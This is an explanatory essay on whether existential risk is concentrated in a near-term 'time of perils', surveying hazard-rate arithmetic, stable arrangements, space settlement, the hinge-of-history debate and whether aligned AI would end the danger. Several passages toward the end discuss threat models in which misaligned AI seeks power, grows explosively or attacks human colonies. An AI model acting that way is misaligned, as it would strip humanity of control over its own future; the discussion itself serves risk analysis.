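# Is existential risk concentrated in the near future, and could stable arrangements keep it low without central control?

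## What it means for risk to fall over time, and for an arrangement to be stable and safe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and existential risk is the chance of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he included any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The loss must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as a disaster humanity could endure, because it could eventually recover. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes early.

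Researchers disagree about how large existential risk is and how it is distributed over time. Many think that most of it lies in the next century or few centuries, and that a civilisation that survives this period will be fairly safe. Others see no reason to expect the risk to decline, or think it could decline only under a world authority whose powers would themselves be dangerous. The open questions are whether the risk declines, and whether arrangements that nobody wants to break, as many consider nuclear deterrence to be, could reduce it without such an authority.

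The usual name for a temporary period of high risk comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1994 imagined civilisations on many planets gaining the power to alter their worlds. Some set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", and the rest perish. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, believes that Sagan influenced the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that if we act wisely humanity "will survive its most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill notes that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, devoted a book to the view, *The Precipice* (2020). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said the period began with the atomic bomb, when the risks humanity poses to itself rose above the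 natural background risk, and that he believes it is the most dangerous period we will ever encounter.

### The hazard rate and the odds of survival

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a particular year or century, assuming civilisation has survived until then. For example, a 20% hazard in the tenth century from now means that a civilisation that reaches that century has a one in five chance of catastrophe during it, however unlikely it was to get that far.

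Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk, which fixes the odds of surviving the whole span. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper on whether faster technological progress makes humanity safer, write the relation as

survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

where e is about 2.718. The exponential comes from compounding: in each short interval the hazard removes a fraction of whatever chance of survival remains. A cumulative risk of 0.1 leaves about a 90% chance of survival, a cumulative risk of 1 leaves 37%, and a cumulative risk of 2 leaves 14%. Cumulative risk in this sense is the area under a curve and can exceed 1. (Some writers use the same words for the plain probability of catastrophe over an interval, which cannot; a forum *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* does so.) To convert a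 20% chance of catastrophe in one century into this currency, take the negative logarithm of the 80% chance of surviving it, which is 0.223.

The formula implies that the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the cumulative risk over all future time is finite. If that total grows without limit, however slowly, catastrophe is eventually certain.

### What "front-loaded" can mean

Calling existential risk front-loaded can mean any of three things, each stronger than the last: that most catastrophes would come early, that the hazard rate falls, or that it falls fast enough to make indefinite survival possible. People often conflate these claims.

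The forum essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* gives a typical statement of the weakest claim, saying that phrases like "the precipice" imply that most existential risk lies in the near future, probably before 2100. This can be true even if the world never gets any safer. Suppose the hazard is 20% a century for ever. The chance of catastrophe within three centuries is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Catastrophe is certain eventually, so about half of all the risk lies in the first three centuries, because a civilisation has to survive the early centuries before it can fail in the later ones. Yet a civilisation that survives those three centuries is no safer than before, since it faces the same 20% hazard in the next. The term "front-loaded risk" is therefore best kept for cases where the hazard rate is high now and falls later, so that survivors are much safer.

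Even a falling hazard may not be enough. If the hazard again starts at 20%, it could halve every century (20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), or it could equal 20% divided by the number of the century (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on). Multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives these results.

| Hazard per century | Alive after 3 centuries | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | Indefinitely |
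|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 51% | 11% | 2 in 10 billion | practically nil | 0 |
| 20% divided by the number of the century | 67% | 54% | 34% | 22% | 0 |
| 20%, halving every century | 68% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

If the hazard halves each century, the cumulative risk levels off at about 0.43 and the probability of long-run survival at about 65%. If the initial hazard is instead divided by the number of the century, it falls to one in 5,000 by the thousandth century, but the cumulative risk still grows without limit because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite sum. In this case, each tenfold lengthening of the span cuts the probability of survival by a little over a third. For the cumulative risk to stay finite, a hazard that falls as a power of time must fall faster than one over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two examples in which a modest change in an exponent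 takes the cumulative risk from finite to infinite and the probability of survival to zero.

The two declining rows are almost the same for the first three centuries. Observing the hazard fall from 20% to 10% and then to about 6% would give good evidence that it is declining, but almost none about whether it is declining fast enough for indefinite survival. Any claim about indefinite survival therefore needs an explanation of why the hazard keeps falling.

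The strongest claim may not matter much, since nothing lasts for ever. Ord asks only for existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". The forum post *What is existential security?* collects the relevant passages from his book. Ord calculates that at a steady risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90.5%. The post adds, in what seems right, that the risk need not keep falling for ever if some outside limit would end humanity anyway. With a trillion years to go before the last stars die, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1%. The risk can also rise now and then, so long as the trend is down.

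The time of perils hypothesis falls between the claims. It holds that a limited period of high hazard will be followed by a lasting period of low hazard if humanity survives. Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the hypothesis, made it precise in *High risk, low reward* as a hazard *r* for *N* centuries, then a much lower constant hazard in every later century. Because the later hazard never reaches zero, indefinite survival is impossible in this model, but the drop greatly increases expected survival time. At a permanent 20% a century, the expected number of further centuries is four. If the hazard is 20% for three centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the expected number is about 513, nearly all of it from the 51% of cases in which humanity survives the first three. MacAskill stresses that the view requires the high hazard to be unusual. If the hazard will be even higher later, the later period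 may matter more, and if it stays high permanently, there is probably no long future to protect.

The estimated hazard can also fall while nothing in the world improves. Someone who gives even odds to a permanent hazard of 20% a century and a permanent hazard of 0.01% would put the risk for the coming century at about 10%. Their estimate for the century after the next twenty, if humanity is still there, would be about 0.24%, because surviving that long would be strong evidence that the low figure was right all along. The researcher Carl Shulman used this kind of reasoning in a 2022 comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. He cited the economist Martin Weitzman's result that over long periods the lowest plausible rate sets the average one, and concluded that a 50% chance of reaching a robustly safe state is enough to make the life expectancy of civilisation very long. The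 arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how much credence the low hazard deserves at the start, and the declining estimate is not evidence that the world is getting safer.

### State risk and transition risk

Whether the hazard falls depends partly on the kind of danger. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as holding large nuclear arsenals or lacking any defence against asteroids. The world runs a transition risk once, while passing from one condition to another, as when a new technology arrives. According to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *State vs. step risk*, which uses "step" for transition, Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

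State risk accumulates with exposure. At 0.1% a year, it amounts to about 5% over fifty years and nearly 10% over a century. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, used 0.1% as the yearly chance of extinction. Matthew Rendall notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that if this rate never changed, the chance of extinction within 5,000 years would be 99.3%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be less than one in 22,000. So a state risk has to be ended or steadily reduced, the sooner the better. Anders Sandberg gave the same advice in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), after applying to the species the survival curves that statisticians draw for individuals. He did not think anyone knew enough to fill in a sensible mortality table.

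A transition risk causes a spike in the hazard that passes by itself. Hurrying or delaying the transition does not generally change the size of the spike, though it may in particular cases, for instance if delay gives people time to take precautions. The hazard falls for good only if risky transitions run out or become safer. A long series of them, each with the same chance of disaster, is as dangerous as a permanent state risk.

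Human activity can create state risks as well as transition risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are dangerous for as long as they exist. A new technology can also bring both kinds of risk. The first engineered pathogen able to kill most people would mark a transition, and if thousands of laboratories could make one, there would be a state risk from then on. The wiki entry associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, so its inference that most existential risk comes from transitions is hasty.

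### Stable, safe and desirable arrangements

A stable equilibrium is an arrangement that no party gains by leaving and that recovers from small shocks. Both conditions are necessary. Two hostile countries that each prefer peace to war are in equilibrium, because neither has a reason to attack, but that equilibrium is fragile if their forces are so quick to react that one false alarm would start a war neither wanted.

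A stable arrangement can still be dangerous while it lasts. Suppose two rivals each have enough weapons to destroy everyone. Neither gains by attacking or by disarming alone, and relations settle down after every quarrel. Suppose also that accidents carry a 1% chance of all-out catastrophe each year. The arrangement is stable by any ordinary standard, but the chance of surviving a century of it is 37%. A safe equilibrium is a stable one whose remaining hazard is low enough, for long enough, to leave good odds of long-run survival. This standard is demanding for an arrangement that has to last. A 90% chance of surviving a million years, with no further improvement, requires a yearly hazard of about one in 9.5 million. An arrangement that only has to last until something safer replaces it can have a much higher yearly hazard. Hazards from separate dangers also add up, so an arrangement that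 prevents nuclear war but does nothing about pandemics can be safe only from nuclear war.

An arrangement can also keep people alive and still be one that nobody should want. In the interview with Fitch, Ord gives the example of a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules the whole world and people live extremely constrained lives. Such a regime might be very stable, and might well keep the chance of extinction close to zero. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, classes a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes as an existential catastrophe that has already happened. This classification follows from the definition of existential catastrophe, and it means the regime cannot be safe even if it prevents extinction. Less extreme cases are harder to classify. An order that keeps everyone alive but leaves most of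 them poor and voiceless for ten thousand years may still permit recovery, in which case it is safe but undesirable.

Desirable arrangements are often unstable. Every country might welcome a worldwide halt to some dangerous line of research, yet each might gain by secretly continuing its own. Unless something removes that incentive, the halt lasts only while every country chooses to comply.

### What counts as centralised control

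The obvious way to remove the temptation is centralised control, which here means one body that can monitor and coerce everyone who could cause a catastrophe. An inspectorate that may look anywhere but cannot punish anyone does not qualify, nor does a group of powers that monitor and restrain one another with no authority above them. How intrusive the control must be depends on who could cause a catastrophe. Authority over a few governments would suffice if they were the only threat, but the body would have to oversee every laboratory if any competent biologist could do the damage.

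Bostrom's "singleton" is a related but broader term for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of his book, describes it as something internally coordinated and without opponents. A singleton could in principle leave most people unwatched, as long as nobody could successfully defy it on the matters it chose to decide.

Lock-in is a different concept. It means fixing values, institutions or shares of power for a very long time. MacAskill treats it as a separate reason to think the present period is decisive, since a technology might soon let the people alive at the time preserve their values indefinitely. A singleton could cause lock-in, but so could several powers that divide the world's resources by a treaty none of them can later escape.

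These lines can be hard to draw in practice. In a list reproduced in the wiki entry *Time of perils*, Shulman proposes that advanced technology will make stable policies possible, such as the same AI police systems enforcing a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This would be complete centralised control if one authority commanded those systems, but it would not be centralised if each state ran its own and could inspect the others', provided that no state could seize the rest.

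## Philosophical arguments that risk will fall, and the objections

The case for expecting existential risk to decline has three premises:

1. New technology, beginning with nuclear weapons, raised the hazard far above its natural level.
2. If humanity survives the next few centuries, it will gain protection against every danger large enough to matter.
3. The protection will last.

Most people in this debate accept that technology raised the hazard. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten thousand from natural causes and one in six from all causes, so on his figures human activity accounts for nearly all of the risk. That gives no reason to expect risk to fall, and Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that it could equally suggest risk will rise. If risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and later technology will be far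 more powerful, then risk should keep rising unless people learn to manage it. The argument that risk will fall therefore depends on its claims about protection.

### Seven reasons to expect protection

In his 2022 forum comment, Shulman gave seven reasons, each about a sentence long, for thinking that the hazard will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives.

1. Wealth and technology will make humanity immune to natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.
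2. Cheap detectors everywhere, physical barriers and sterilisation will protect civilisation from biological threats, including engineered pandemics.
3. Advanced technology will let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter, the long cold spell that smoke from burning cities could cause. A nuclear war might then ruin the countries that fought it without endangering everyone else.
4. Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so that industry can regrow after a disruption. This would remove the danger that a disaster short of extinction leads to a permanent collapse.
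5. Settlements in space will survive disasters that strike only one place.
6. Aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match those of the people it serves, will block threats from misaligned AI and many other threats besides.
7. Advanced technology will allow stable policies, such as an AI-policed ban on war, and so remove the danger of deliberate war.

The reasons about pathogens and AI matter most. Ord estimates that misaligned AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of this century's risk, engineered pandemics about 3, and unforeseen man-made dangers another 3. None of the reasons listed is specifically about unforeseen dangers, although local industry and space settlements would help people recover from some of them, and a capable, well-meaning AI might spot others in time.

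Shulman's point about stable policies includes the more general claim that the world will keep changing until it reaches a stable situation and then stay there. This has some merit, since unstable arrangements do not last. But extinction is also permanent, so the outcome depends on whether lasting safety or extinction comes first. Suppose each century brings a 5% chance of reaching lasting safety and a 5% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise leaves things as they were. The chance of ending up safe is then 50%. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% a century, the chance of ending up safe falls to one in five. The stable situation could also be dangerous or tyrannical.

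Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a robustly safe state. Asked how much risk would remain there, he guessed about one in a million per century, roughly the rate at which he expects encounters with alien civilisations. He excluded stranger possibilities, such as the world being a computer simulation that somebody switches off. At that rate humanity would last 100 million years on average, which easily meets the standard for a safe equilibrium. However, the seven reasons behind his guess are sketches of mechanisms that do not yet exist.

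### Wisdom, and the dangers of protective technology

Sagan and Ord put more weight on wisdom than Shulman does. They think humanity's power has outrun its wisdom, and that risk will fall when wisdom catches up. Thorstad objects that neither explains what becoming wise would involve, why anyone should expect it, or how it would cut risk by the enormous factor the hypothesis requires. Bostrom has written that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad considers this a reasonable hope, but thinks such a rise would be far too little to end the danger. He notes that Bostrom attributes the expectation to an imagined optimist and does not claim, even on the optimist's behalf, that the rise would be enough.

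In Ord's more developed version of the argument, humanity is a collective agent still in its infancy, which could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stayed much as they are. Thorstad examines two of these virtues, unity and patience. A more united world would consider everyone's safety, whereas each country now considers mainly its own. But a country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to protect that twentieth of humanity, so unification could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to its government. By comparison, cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% a century means reducing it by a factor of 200. Some countries have tried to make government more patient through citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations, but Thorstad doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

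Thorstad is right that nobody has supplied the mechanism. His limit on how much unity could reduce risk is less convincing, because it considers only how much more a united world would care about the risk. Countries build dangerous weapons largely because they fear one another, so if they became a single actor, most of the reason for the weapons would disappear, even if people cared no more about the distant future. But unity on this scale looks very much like a world government, whose dangers are the reason for looking for an alternative.

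Protective technology can also be dangerous. Thorstad uses the example of asteroid deflection to challenge the economic argument that rich societies will eventually spend enough to make themselves safe. Full protection from asteroids requires the ability to change their course, and anyone with that ability could steer one towards the Earth. Ord and others think military or commercial misuse is more likely than a natural impact, so they consider deflection research a bad idea. Humanity can do without this protection because the natural risk is so small, but it could not so easily do without protection against engineered pathogens or hostile AI.

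The objection applies to some technologies more than others. Air filters and food stockpiles are of little use to an attacker, so improving them carries no obvious new risk. An AI able to police the whole world could be very useful to an attacker. Shulman's seven reasons involve both kinds of technology, and the reasons that address the largest risks tend to rely on the more dangerous kind.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy known to threaten the survival of the species that has it, and that every major capability it confers brings a matching risk. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without endangering themselves, while humans acquired the means to destroy themselves within about 300,000. If the pattern is a law, new dangers will keep arriving for as long as capabilities grow. But the evidence for it is a single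 intelligent species, compared with an animal that is well known because it has survived so long. This evidence fits the first premise, that technology raised the hazard, but it cannot show whether the hazard later falls, since no species has yet reached the later stage.

### Whether settling space would help

In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, Parfit gave one explicit argument that the danger is temporary. A large asteroid could end human history, so people should start settling other worlds, and once they have spread out, humanity will be in a less critical period. MacAskill, who transcribes the remark, replies that the gain would be small. The yearly chance of such a collision is about one in a hundred million. Astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across and over 95% of those more than 1 km across, and some people would probably survive an impact.

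Thorstad thinks settling other planets would protect well against natural disasters but do little against the larger dangers. A volcano or an asteroid will almost never strike two planets in quick succession, but removing every natural risk would leave Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk practically unchanged. People who could release a pathogen that kills everyone on Earth could presumably get it to Mars as well, and a few Martian colonists would hardly be an obstacle to a machine that had taken control of all life on Earth.

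Greater distances would help more. The astronomer Ćirković notes that if nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years would have years to prepare for a catastrophe moving between its star systems. Thorstad accepts this but thinks humanity is many millennia from spreading that far, which is too late to help. At a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about one in 70,000. MacAskill also expects humanity to remain mainly on Earth for perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then within the solar system for much longer.

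Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, defends settlement on the grounds that distance makes war difficult and removes most of the reasons for it. The Amazon may similarly have helped keep the peace in South America by limiting contact between its states. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has warned that a settled solar system would resemble the Polynesian islands with hydrogen bombs. Rendall answers that the bombs matter less if they take a long time to arrive and the target can see them coming.

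His other argument concerns dangers that spread as information, such as misaligned AI or a pernicious ideology. These can travel at the speed of light, which is why Ord thinks unaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. Rendall replies that such dangers need somebody to receive them. Some groups would settle distant worlds to get away from everyone else, for religious or moral reasons or to preserve humanity, and would work hard to block all contact. Others might give up modern technology. Only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

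Several readers of the post were not persuaded. One argued that an AI bent on extinction would not need a receiver, because a killer probe is much easier to send than a human colony. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and the colonies would be fragile and dependent on advanced technology. Rendall thought such an attack would require a strange set of motives. The reader replied that an AI with a reason to kill isolated islanders on Earth, such as a need for every available resource, would have the same reason to attack an isolated colony. Another reader argued that more colonies could increase risk, since each would be another place where somebody might build self-replicating weapons or something worse, and no government could supervise settlements light years apart.

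Much of this disagreement is about whether disasters would be independent. Suppose there are ten settlements, each with a 20% chance of being destroyed in a given century. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in ten million. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys them all, the chance of losing everything rises to about 1%. Beyond the first few settlements, extra ones make almost no difference unless they are immune to the common danger. Rendall's hermit colonies are the right kind of answer to this problem, but isolation protects them only from threats that can't reach them unless they allow contact. Less isolated colonies could still be useful against a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic, if they could outlast it and then return to Earth.

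### How surprising a temporary danger would be

Thorstad treats a short period of high risk followed by very low risk as a striking hypothesis that needs strong support. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that all the alternatives are striking too. Someone who accepts that risk is high this century can believe that it has always been high, that it was low and will stay high from now on, or that it was low and will be low again.

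Humanity's survival is evidence against the idea that risk has always been high. At 20% a century, the chance of getting through the 6,000 years of civilisation would have been about one in 650,000, and there are few signs of near misses before 1900. Survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would be here to consider the question if humanity had died out, but this does less to explain the lack of near misses. The remaining possibilities are that risk has risen permanently or temporarily. According to the reply, both are surprising mostly because they involve a jump to a high level of risk. Thorstad's opponents already accept that jump, so they have no particular reason to assume that the new level is permanent. The dangers that individual people face, such as infections and bullets, usually pass or kill quickly, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death in period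 after period. The writer concluded that a lack of good arguments for a temporary danger is not enough by itself to push its probability below 10%.

Another participant objected that the hypothesis is more specific than "low again later". It requires a short period of high risk followed by very low risk, which happens in only a fraction of the possible futures in which risk declines. Danger is also likely to continue under many simple patterns. If large changes in risk are rare, for example, the present level will probably persist, and if risk oscillates slowly, it may stay high for a long time and rise again after it falls. The first writer conceded having overlooked oscillation, and accepted that such considerations might lower the starting probability of a temporary danger to well below 10%, perhaps to 1% or even 0.1%, but not to one in 100,000.

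The exchange shows that "things will stay as they are" is a hypothesis like any other, and that there is no special reason to treat it as the default. But analogies with bullets and infections provide little evidence about dangers from technology, and both participants recognised that whether risk will fall depends mainly on what future technology will be like.

### The hinge of history

MacAskill is suspicious for a different reason. He doubts Parfit's suggestion, made in remarks about the "hinge of history", that the people alive today could be among the most influential who will ever live. He defines a time's influence as the expected good someone can do by directly spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it for later.

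His main argument assumes that, before looking at the evidence, people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity settles a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in a hundred million.

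People often rightly believe very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet anyone who sees the cards dealt in that order believes it. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like seeing the cards come out in perfect sequence, which would make a sensible person suspect that nobody had shuffled them. With the hinge claim, the suspicion falls on one's own reasoning, because current events are more salient than past or future ones, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to think the risk is high. More than two thousand years ago, a minister of the Qin dynasty told his ruler that their opportunity to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Raising the hinge claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than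 if it were false. That ratio is about three for a borderline significant result in a good clinical trial, and the arguments for the hinge claim are informal.

He also argues that later people should be able to do more good with the same resources, because knowledge has improved over time and will probably continue to improve. Someone in Europe in 1600 who wanted to improve the long-run future had little idea what the risks were and held many moral beliefs that now seem appalling.

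MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Everyone lives on one planet, and economic growth is extraordinarily fast. The current rate cannot last, because even at 2% a year, ten thousand years of growth would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth also means that humanity is moving quickly through the possible inventions, including any decisive ones. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but that this gives little reason to think they live in this century in particular.

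In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will have an astronomically large future. Anyone who knew this version to be true would know that extinction was not coming soon, and would see no urgency in preventing it. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that survival is especially uncertain now.

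Mogensen shows that the starting probability is no longer tiny if the argument is repaired in the obvious way, by assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. If *N* is the number of people alive now or in the future, counted in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/*N* for any known *N*. When *N* is uncertain, the chance is the average of 1/*N* over the possibilities, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of *N*. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or about one in 77,000. This is about thirteen orders of magnitude more than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. A small chance of a huge future can make the average of *N* astronomical, but the average of 1/*N* depends mostly on the chance of a short future.

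Mogensen also finds the argument from the trend unclear, because it depends on a distinction between spending and investing that MacAskill never makes precise. Recruiting more altruists counts as investing, for instance, yet changing a society's values for centuries apparently counts as spending. If the good that people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, the upward trend in the latter is no reason to wait.

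More fundamentally, how much influence people have over the future is a separate question from how much danger they face. MacAskill himself says that a period of high risk would be of only historical interest if nobody could do anything about it. A century with a 20% hazard that no one can alter is very dangerous but offers little influence over survival, while one with a 2% hazard that a cheap programme could halve is safer and far more influential. Future people might also have better chances to do good for reasons unrelated to extinction. So MacAskill could be entirely right about influence even if the hazard is at its peak now. His warning about biased reasoning also applies to estimates of danger, but his odds of one in a million trillion do not.

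### Whether AI would end the danger

In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI will end the time of perils, perhaps by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk. He says the questions it raises are too difficult to treat in a paper. His scepticism therefore covers only the other routes to safety, though the AI route has the most support. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records five speakers who argue that superintelligent AI could solve threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

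Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* takes up the omission. He regards superintelligent AI as a transition risk with only one "trial", a term he borrows from the economist Talbot Page. Either superintelligence is impossible, or people build it and survive, or it kills them. Treating AI as a risk that recurs every year would therefore greatly exaggerate the chance of eventual catastrophe. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all its rivals might also neutralise the other existential risks. Rendall gives a 5% or 10% chance that AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. He calls this a subjective judgement, but is fairly confident that 0.5% would be too low. These odds are high enough to support his argument that concern for the distant future need not depend on tiny probabilities. They are far more pessimistic than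 Shulman's, and imply that humanity will probably not achieve lasting safety.

The phrase "one trial" also covers two different questions. The first is whether superintelligence is possible, which has a single answer, so that risk does not recur each year. The second is whether a given system turns out to be safe, which arises again with every new system and every new developer. One success therefore ends the danger only if it prevents later failures. Rendall recognises this, and says that some risk might persist unless a benign system gains a permanent advantage.

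Shulman argues that the risk from misaligned AI would fall. When a forum reader suggested that it might still be 1–5% a century in a world with aligned AI, he answered that the first misaligned systems are dangerous because so many resources are still unclaimed. The solar system has the resources for trillions of AI systems for every person alive, and a rogue system that arrived early could grow explosively. Once aligned systems had filled that space, a newcomer would have no spare energy to grow, and AI police would vastly outnumber it. Unlike the appeal to wisdom, this argument gives a definite reason why the danger should pass. But it assumes that all the aligned systems really are aligned and will stay that way, and that a small attacker cannot do disproportionate damage, for instance with a pathogen.

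Some recent work takes the opposite view, that AI would prolong the danger. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that the most serious risks come from within human society, with AI amplifying existing strategies, incentives and failures of coordination. It accepts that AI can hit particular firms or states as a sudden external shock. But if it is right about the deeper cause, surviving the arrival of AI would not remove the danger, because the institutions behind it would remain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which background extinction risk rises as AI raises output. The hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth makes it rise by the same amount every year. If it started at zero and rose by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, humanity would last about 125 years on average. The model assumes that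 the hazard rises, so it is not evidence that AI would have this effect.

David Bernard's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities is the most systematic attempt to list the assumptions behind the optimistic view of AI. It examines the argument that AI makes the present dangerous, that aligned AI would then make the world safe, and that reducing existential risk is therefore overwhelmingly valuable. Bernard divides this argument into 18 premises and takes the first five from an analysis of power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

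| Part of the argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| Risk is high now | 1. Advanced AI that plans strategically becomes possible and affordable. 2. There are strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Some misaligned AI is deployed and seeks power. 5. Some of it permanently disempowers humanity. 6. Other risks are significant but do not end humanity first. |
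| Aligned AI greatly reduces risk | 7. It can solve the other existential risks. 8. It eliminates the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. No bad actor ever controls AI that simply follows its developer's intentions. 11. There are no unknown dangers that it fails to handle. |
| The future is large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. 13. Human lives are good. 14. Animal lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter, and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity meets no aliens. |
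| Morality gives this future great weight | 17. The value of the world is the sum of the value within it. 18. Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, or at least do not count for less and less the later they come. |

If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a probability of 50%, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Rethink Priorities thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, but it offers these figures only as an illustration and warns that they are open to the "multiple stage fallacy", which is dividing a claim into many steps, giving each a middling probability and multiplying, without asking how likely each step is if the others hold or whether the conclusion could be true without it.

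Five of the premises bear on whether risk falls, and they concern what aligned AI could do and go on doing. Most of the others, such as those about the lives of animals and the right theory of value, affect only how much survival is worth. The five are correlated. As the report notes, an AI able to solve every other existential risk is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. If the five were independent and each had a 50% probability, the chance that all of them are true would be about 3%. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that AI turns out to be able to control the world's dangers, and that each premise is 90% likely if it does and 10% likely if it does not. Each premise still has a 50% probability overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30%.

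Some of the premises are also stronger than necessary. AI does not have to stay aligned forever if it stays aligned long enough to help people build other defences. A bad actor who controls one system among many might also fail to do much harm. Routes to safety that do not depend on AI would raise the odds further.

The premises can also be negatively correlated, so that if one holds, another becomes less likely. Multiplying their separate probabilities then overestimates the chance that they all hold. For example, the report suggests that developers may have to give up some capability to keep AI aligned, which would make it less able to deal with other dangers. It also raises the question of what freedoms people would have to surrender to an AI strong enough to stop every misaligned rival. The stronger that AI is, the more a bad actor would gain by capturing it.

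## Mathematical and economic models of risk over time

The value of making this century safer depends on how safe later centuries will be. Ord and Thomas Adamczewski explored this with simple models of the value of the future, which Thorstad extends in *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest version, every century has the same hazard *r*, every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* at a hazard of 20% and 999*v* at a hazard of 0.1%.

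If we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risk alone, the benefit is *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century, and removing this century's risk completely is worth one century. The benefit doesn't depend on the hazard, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save. At a hazard of 20% per century, a 10% cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survivors can expect five centuries, counting this one, so the gain is a tenth of a century. At 0.1%, the same cut adds only 0.01 percentage points, but survivors can expect a thousand centuries, so the gain is the same.

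Many people who think existential risk is very high also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile, and he tries several ways of doing so. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth half a century when the risk is 20% per century. If value grows with the square of the number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. At a risk of 0.02% per century, these figures become 500 and about 5 million, so growth mostly strengthens the case for reducing risk if risk is already low. Even cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, starting from 20%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

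A falling hazard makes much more difference. The table gives some of Thorstad's results for the benefit of cutting this century's risk by 10%, measured in centuries of value, when the hazard is 20% during a perilous period and much lower afterwards.

| Hazard per century after the perilous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
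| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

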